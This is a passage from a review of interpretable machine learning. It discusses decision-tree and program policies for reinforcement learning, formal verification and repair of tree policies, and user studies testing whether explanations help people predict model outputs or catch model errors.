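### Why the loss depends on the task

As with the protein classifiers, a tree is readable only if its inputs mean something to a person, and a single pixel gives little information about where the ball is in Pong. Researchers therefore usually give the tree a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Another program has to find these objects in the image, and the tree can't correct that program's mistakes. The tree for Ms. Pac-Man in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) instead uses 16 numbers from inside a neural network. A person can follow its first test, which is whether feature 12 is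 at most 14,173.283, but can't tell what feature 12 represents in the game.

Simple policies that perform well are harder to find when the input contains more numbers. Kohler and colleagues described Pong with 20 numbers and Seaquest with 180, and the size of the input was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

Trees do well when the inputs are categories, such as whether the square ahead contains lava. In one grid world with lava, the directly trained tree scored 0.95 and the neural network 0.76. Smooth control is harder because each leaf normally gives a single fixed action. If the right force on a cart rises steadily from −1 to 1 as the pole's angle changes, a tree with eight equal steps is off by up to 0.125, and halving that error takes 16 leaves. If the force depends on both the angle and the speed, eight steps for each input take 64 leaves. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs,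 and eight steps for each would take more than 10¹⁵ leaves. Real trees need far fewer because the robot reaches only a small part of the input space. Even so, a linear policy can represent a smooth slope with one weight per input.

Small errors also add up over a long run. If a policy makes a fatal mistake in one step out of 1,000 on average, and each step is independent, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. When one mistake can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's limit on the reward an imitator loses over *T* steps grows with *T*². With the weights Bastani and colleagues use, the limit grows only with *T*, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states. The proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so VIPER has no such guarantee.

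### Short programs

A program can contain formulas as well as if-else tests, so it doesn't need to approximate a slope with steps. The designer still has to decide what the program may contain. *DiPRL* (2026) learns programs made only of if-else rules and warns that they may be readable but suboptimal when a task needs loops. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, although deeper ones could perform better.

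Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, didn't use a neural expert. A language model wrote a short Python policy for an Atari game from a list of objects, saw how the policy played, and revised it, up to 20 times. An early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The language model saw that the paddle kept arriving late and changed the target to

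ball height + 5 × vertical speed.

It also cut the distance at which the paddle stopped moving from 8 pixels to 4. The next game ended at +18. An ordinary tree would need many questions to approximate this formula because the formula combines two inputs.

The programs beat PPO, a standard way to train neural policies, on three of six games and lost on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. PPO trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 on most games. The reported scores come from each run's best game, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a program plays. Revision was also erratic, and 72% of the games scored below the best so far in their run.

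For simulated robots, the language model writes only the features, such as a joint's speed or a regular rhythm, and a search algorithm fits the weights that turn them into motor commands. A person can read each feature, but each command is a weighted sum of many features.

### Reading, verifying and repairing a policy

Marton and colleagues found a fault in an agent by reading its decision tree. In a grid world where the goal was always in the same corner, the agent reached it every time. The tree had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, but it had no rule about the goal. As the researchers expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. When they retrained the tree with random positions, it learned to recognise the goal. Neural policies failed in the same way, but the researchers could not have predicted this from the weights.

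Trees are also easier to verify, meaning to prove that the policy meets a requirement in every possible case. Bastani and colleagues verified a tree policy for a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Each leaf assigns one action to a region of states, and within each region the ball and paddle move according to linear equations. A solver looks for any starting position from which the ball gets past the paddle, and if none exists, the policy can never lose.

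The researchers' 31-node tree had a perfect score over 50 test games, but the solver found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that case, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. The original network did not lose from that position, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose from others.

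*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair. For cart-pole, the program starts with a box containing every allowed starting state. If the tree branches on whether the pole leans right, the program splits the box in two, and each half has its own action. For each half, the program calculates a new box containing every state the cart could reach next, and it repeats this step by step. When a box includes a state where the pole has fallen, the program traces back to earlier states and starts half of the next training runs there.

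In 53 of 60 runs on mountain car, this turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, well short of 200. One cart-pole tree was proved safe for only 27 steps despite its nearly perfect average score. It might be safe for longer, because the boxes can include states that the cart would never reach.

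Proving something about a decision tree doesn't prove it about the neural network the tree imitates. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified trees that imitate the neural networks controlling cooperating agents, then tested the networks in simulation. The results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is encouraging, but simulations can miss the rare failures that a proof is meant to rule out.

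Another option is to let the network act and add a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that a single decision tree for a whole shield is usually too large to read. They instead use one small tree to sort situations by risk and build more small trees when someone asks about a particular situation. People can then read why the shield blocked an action, but not why the network chose a particular action from those the shield allowed.

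## Do people check interpretable systems better?

Marton and colleagues were reading a decision tree they had trained themselves when they noticed that their grid-world agent had no rule about the goal. A doctor or tax assessor usually works with a model someone else built, and sees it one case at a time. Several research groups have measured how well people do under those conditions.

### Predicting apartment prices

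Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and whether participants could see how much each input added to the price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

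The first experiment split 1,250 people into five groups of about 250, one of which had no model. After practicing on 10 apartments, participants estimated the selling prices of 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments were traps. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, and neither accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the models priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom.

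People who could see the two-input model's workings were clearly the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on average than they were.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who couldn't. For the one with two bathrooms, people who could see the workings gave estimates further from the real selling price than those who couldn't, and the group without a model came closest to that price.

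The other experiments changed the conditions:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Were people who saw the workings worse at correcting large mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates first | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

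In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

### Why did seeing the workings make people worse?

The researchers suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment itself. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or stated. Someone who correctly predicts that the model's estimate will be $1.5 million may then find it hard to settle on a much lower price.

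Both ideas fit the third experiment, in which participants estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model. This let them look at each apartment without distraction and anchor on their own estimates.

The fourth experiment used only the two-input model. Participants no longer guessed what it would predict, which removed one source of anchoring. Half of them saw a message in red saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't get the message, people who could see the model's workings again stayed closer to its inflated predictions. The message improved estimates, and seeing the workings then made no significant difference.

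People could therefore correct the model once they noticed what was odd about the apartment. This fits the idea of information overload, although two weights are not much information. The message might also have helped people who trusted the visible model too much to look closely. People reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the eight-input black box in the first experiment, but not in the second.

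The researchers suggest that software could flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide the model's workings until someone wants to see them. They also note that they designed the traps by reading the model, whose large weight on bathrooms was easy to see. The visible weights helped people looking for a fault in the model but hindered people pricing an apartment.

### Are simple models easier to understand?

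In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption that simple models are always easier to understand. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about models that predict which students will fail, and 168 people who worked in real estate about models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box.

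The black box was a random forest. Some participants also saw explanations from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. All participants saw how important each input was overall.

Participants predicted the model's answer for one student or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall. Their performance on either task did not differ significantly between interpretable models and black boxes. They predicted the random forest's answers most successfully, without SHAP in the school survey and with it in the housing survey. They had the most trouble naming the most important input for the decision tree, because many chose the input in its first question or in one of its last.

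Bell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model did not differ on any of their four measures, including how well people felt they understood the model and how confusing they found it. But participants in both surveys found the interpretable models significantly more confusing. This contradicts that conclusion and supports their main argument that extra information can make a model harder to use.

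The lack of a difference in the two tasks is weaker evidence. Each person did each task only once per model, so the surveys could easily have missed a moderate difference. A yes-or-no answer is also easy to guess. For example, a teacher who sees that past failures matter most can guess that a student with several of them will fail, without knowing how the forest combines its inputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for a price, which is much harder to guess, and found a clear advantage for the small visible model. Some participants also misunderstood the question about the most important input, thinking it referred to the particular student or house they were shown.

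Bell and colleagues also suggest that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand, but their evidence comes partly from different models. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, XGBoost was correct for about 85% and the best interpretable model for about 78%. But survey participants used the random forest, which was also correct for about 78%. On the school data, the best black box and the best interpretable model tied at 77%.

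### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

A model can be simple in several ways, and some matter more to readers than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* tested them separately, using hand-written rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that followed from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly when the rules became more complex.

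| Addition to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more rule | About 1 second |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition each time the concept came up than when the rules used a name for it and defined that name on a separate line. This could matter for concept bottlenecks, and for planning operators such as "log in" that stand for several steps. However, the participants were seeing every concept for the first time, whereas a radiologist already knows what a bone spur is.

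None of the additions significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when judging the effect of a change than when choosing a recommendation, and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer.

These times come from people who had already shown that they could follow such rules. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Many of the people excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but the results may still overstate how well an average user would do.

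### Telling right image predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people notice when an image classifier is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering four methods:

- **GradCAM** is a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction.
- **BagNet** is interpretable by design. It adds up the evidence for each class from small patches of the image, which people can see as a heat map.
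- **ProtoPNet** is also interpretable by design. It compares parts of the image with parts of training photographs, called prototypes.
- **ProtoTree** arranges comparisons of this kind in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers left out the names of the answers to make people rely on the explanations. These are the results for bird photographs:

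| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct answer chosen from four, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. BagNet and ProtoPNet helped somewhat. People using them accepted correct predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about five points or less for GradCAM and ProtoTree.

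When people chose among four answers, GradCAM's heat maps gave the best result in cases where the model was right. When the model was wrong, only 26.4% found the correct answer, but 53.6% could tell which answer the model had chosen. The heat maps pointed people to the model's answer, so they helped people find the correct answer only when the model was right.

People often couldn't identify which class BagNet had output, even though it always outputs the class with the most strongly coloured heat map. They identified the class only about half the time when BagNet was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. The heat maps for the leading classes looked too similar to compare by eye, so knowing the rule was not enough to predict the output.

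Participants' ratings of how similar two parts of an image were had almost no relation to ProtoTree's ratings, with a correlation of 0.06. They understood how decision trees work, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. But if people can't see why the model rates two parts as similar, they can read each step of its tree without being able to judge it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid the model's similarity scores, so participants did not see the process the model follows. It also argues that people's detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. A full ProtoTree has 511 questions, and participants answered only the last two on a path. But Kim and colleagues simplified the tests because the full explanations overwhelmed people in early trials. A more complete display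 would represent the models better but might be even harder to use.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. People might therefore accept lower accuracy to get explanations that hardly help them notice mistakes.

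### When can a person verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a general reason for such results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves joint decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the answer is correct. Their standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Following the path is much faster than searching the maze, so a person can quickly confirm a correct answer. If the path runs into a wall, the person has to search, because there may be another way through.

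Even a very inaccurate AI can be useful under these conditions. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time but can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves the other problems alone, which gives an accuracy of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A list of weights shows how a model arrived at a price, but not whether the price is right. When a model predicts whether someone will be arrested in the next two years, nobody can verify the prediction at the time, because the outcome depends partly on chance. This complicates the case for simple models, because they lose the least accuracy on noisy data of this kind, where people are also least able to verify a single prediction.

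Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the five successes came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which are unlike most of the other tasks.

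The apartment and bird experiments are among the 21 failures and fit the argument well, as do the results for OpenAI's contractors, who could check each step of a maths solution. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think an explanation that a person can verify is more useful than one that accurately describes the model.

The red warning in the apartment experiment fits this argument less well. It improved people's estimates by showing them when to be suspicious, even though it gave them no way to verify a price. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help by exposing an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They expect this to be rare, because a model's reasons can be plausible when its answer is wrong, or bad when its answer is right.

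### Checking a plan

A person can trace a route on a map to verify that it reaches its destination, but verifying that no better route exists is harder. Fok and Weld expect that if an AI picks the nearest of three exits from a maze and draws only the path to it, the drawing won't do much to help a person verify that choice. The person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

Players of the search-and-rescue game had to answer this harder question. Before running the game, Chakraborti and colleagues asked 22 people to explain a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most participants marked every difference between the two maps when there was no limit on the explanation, but only the differences that made the route optimal when asked to be brief. Participants were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some also compared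 the route with one the teammate might have expected.

Most players who asked for an explanation in the game then gave the right answer, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was optimal, so a player who trusted the robot without checking would have been right every time.

Other players received only the corrections that concerned actions in the plan. On some maps, these proved that the route would work but not that it was the best. Most players recognised this too, which suggests that they reasoned about the corrected map. They could not check whether the corrections were true. Most also said that their trust in the robot had grown, but the robot never proposed an unworkable plan in the game they played.

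In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of explanations matters. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with the help of a planner. Many of the 19 goals conflicted. For example, the parent could not both cook dinner and take the children to a match. Only the participant knew how many points each goal was worth, and the best possible total was 27.

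Participants chose a set of goals, and the planner reported whether it could achieve them all. They could then ask questions such as what would happen if they added another goal. The same algorithm worked out the conflicts between goals for everyone. However, 65 people chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates, while the other 66 could ask a language model questions in their own words.

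The language-model group scored 20.8 points on average and the template group 20.5. The difference was not significant, but the language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. People in this group who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33), but this may be because more motivated people both asked more questions and worked harder.

The study does not show how much either kind of explanation helped, because it had no group without explanations. The researchers left that group out because an earlier experiment had found explanations of this kind better than none. Participants could verify a conflict by asking the planner to achieve both goals, so the task came close to what Fok and Weld recommend. But the researchers planted no false explanations, so they did not test whether people would notice one.

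### Which kinds of checking do the experiments support?

The table sorts the results by what people had to do.

| Study | Predict the output | Judge the effect of a change | Find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Better with a small visible model | Not tested | Worse or no better with a visible model |
| Bell and colleagues | No clear difference | Not tested | Not tested |
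| *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* | Possible, but slower with new concepts | The hardest task | Only whether an answer fits the rules |
| Kim and colleagues | Difficult, even with BagNet | Not tested | Little help |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Only whether a plan fits the corrected map |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Not tested | Similar scores with both kinds of explanation | Not tested |

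These experiments provide the strongest evidence that interpretable models help people when the task is to predict the output of a very small model. They provide almost no evidence that interpretable models help people notice when a particular answer is wrong. None of them had people correct the concepts in a concept bottleneck.

Rudin and colleagues argue that black boxes are hard for people to examine and question, even with explanations, and that interpretable models don't have these problems. The apartment experiments contradict the second claim for people who judge one case at a time. But Rudin's argument also covers people who examine a whole model, such as the doctors who recognised the false lesson about asthma in the pneumonia data. Fok and Weld exclude this kind of work from their argument and think explanations may be more useful for it. A test would give doctors or auditors several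 hours to find planted faults in an interpretable model, and compare them with a group that had a black box and good post-hoc tools.
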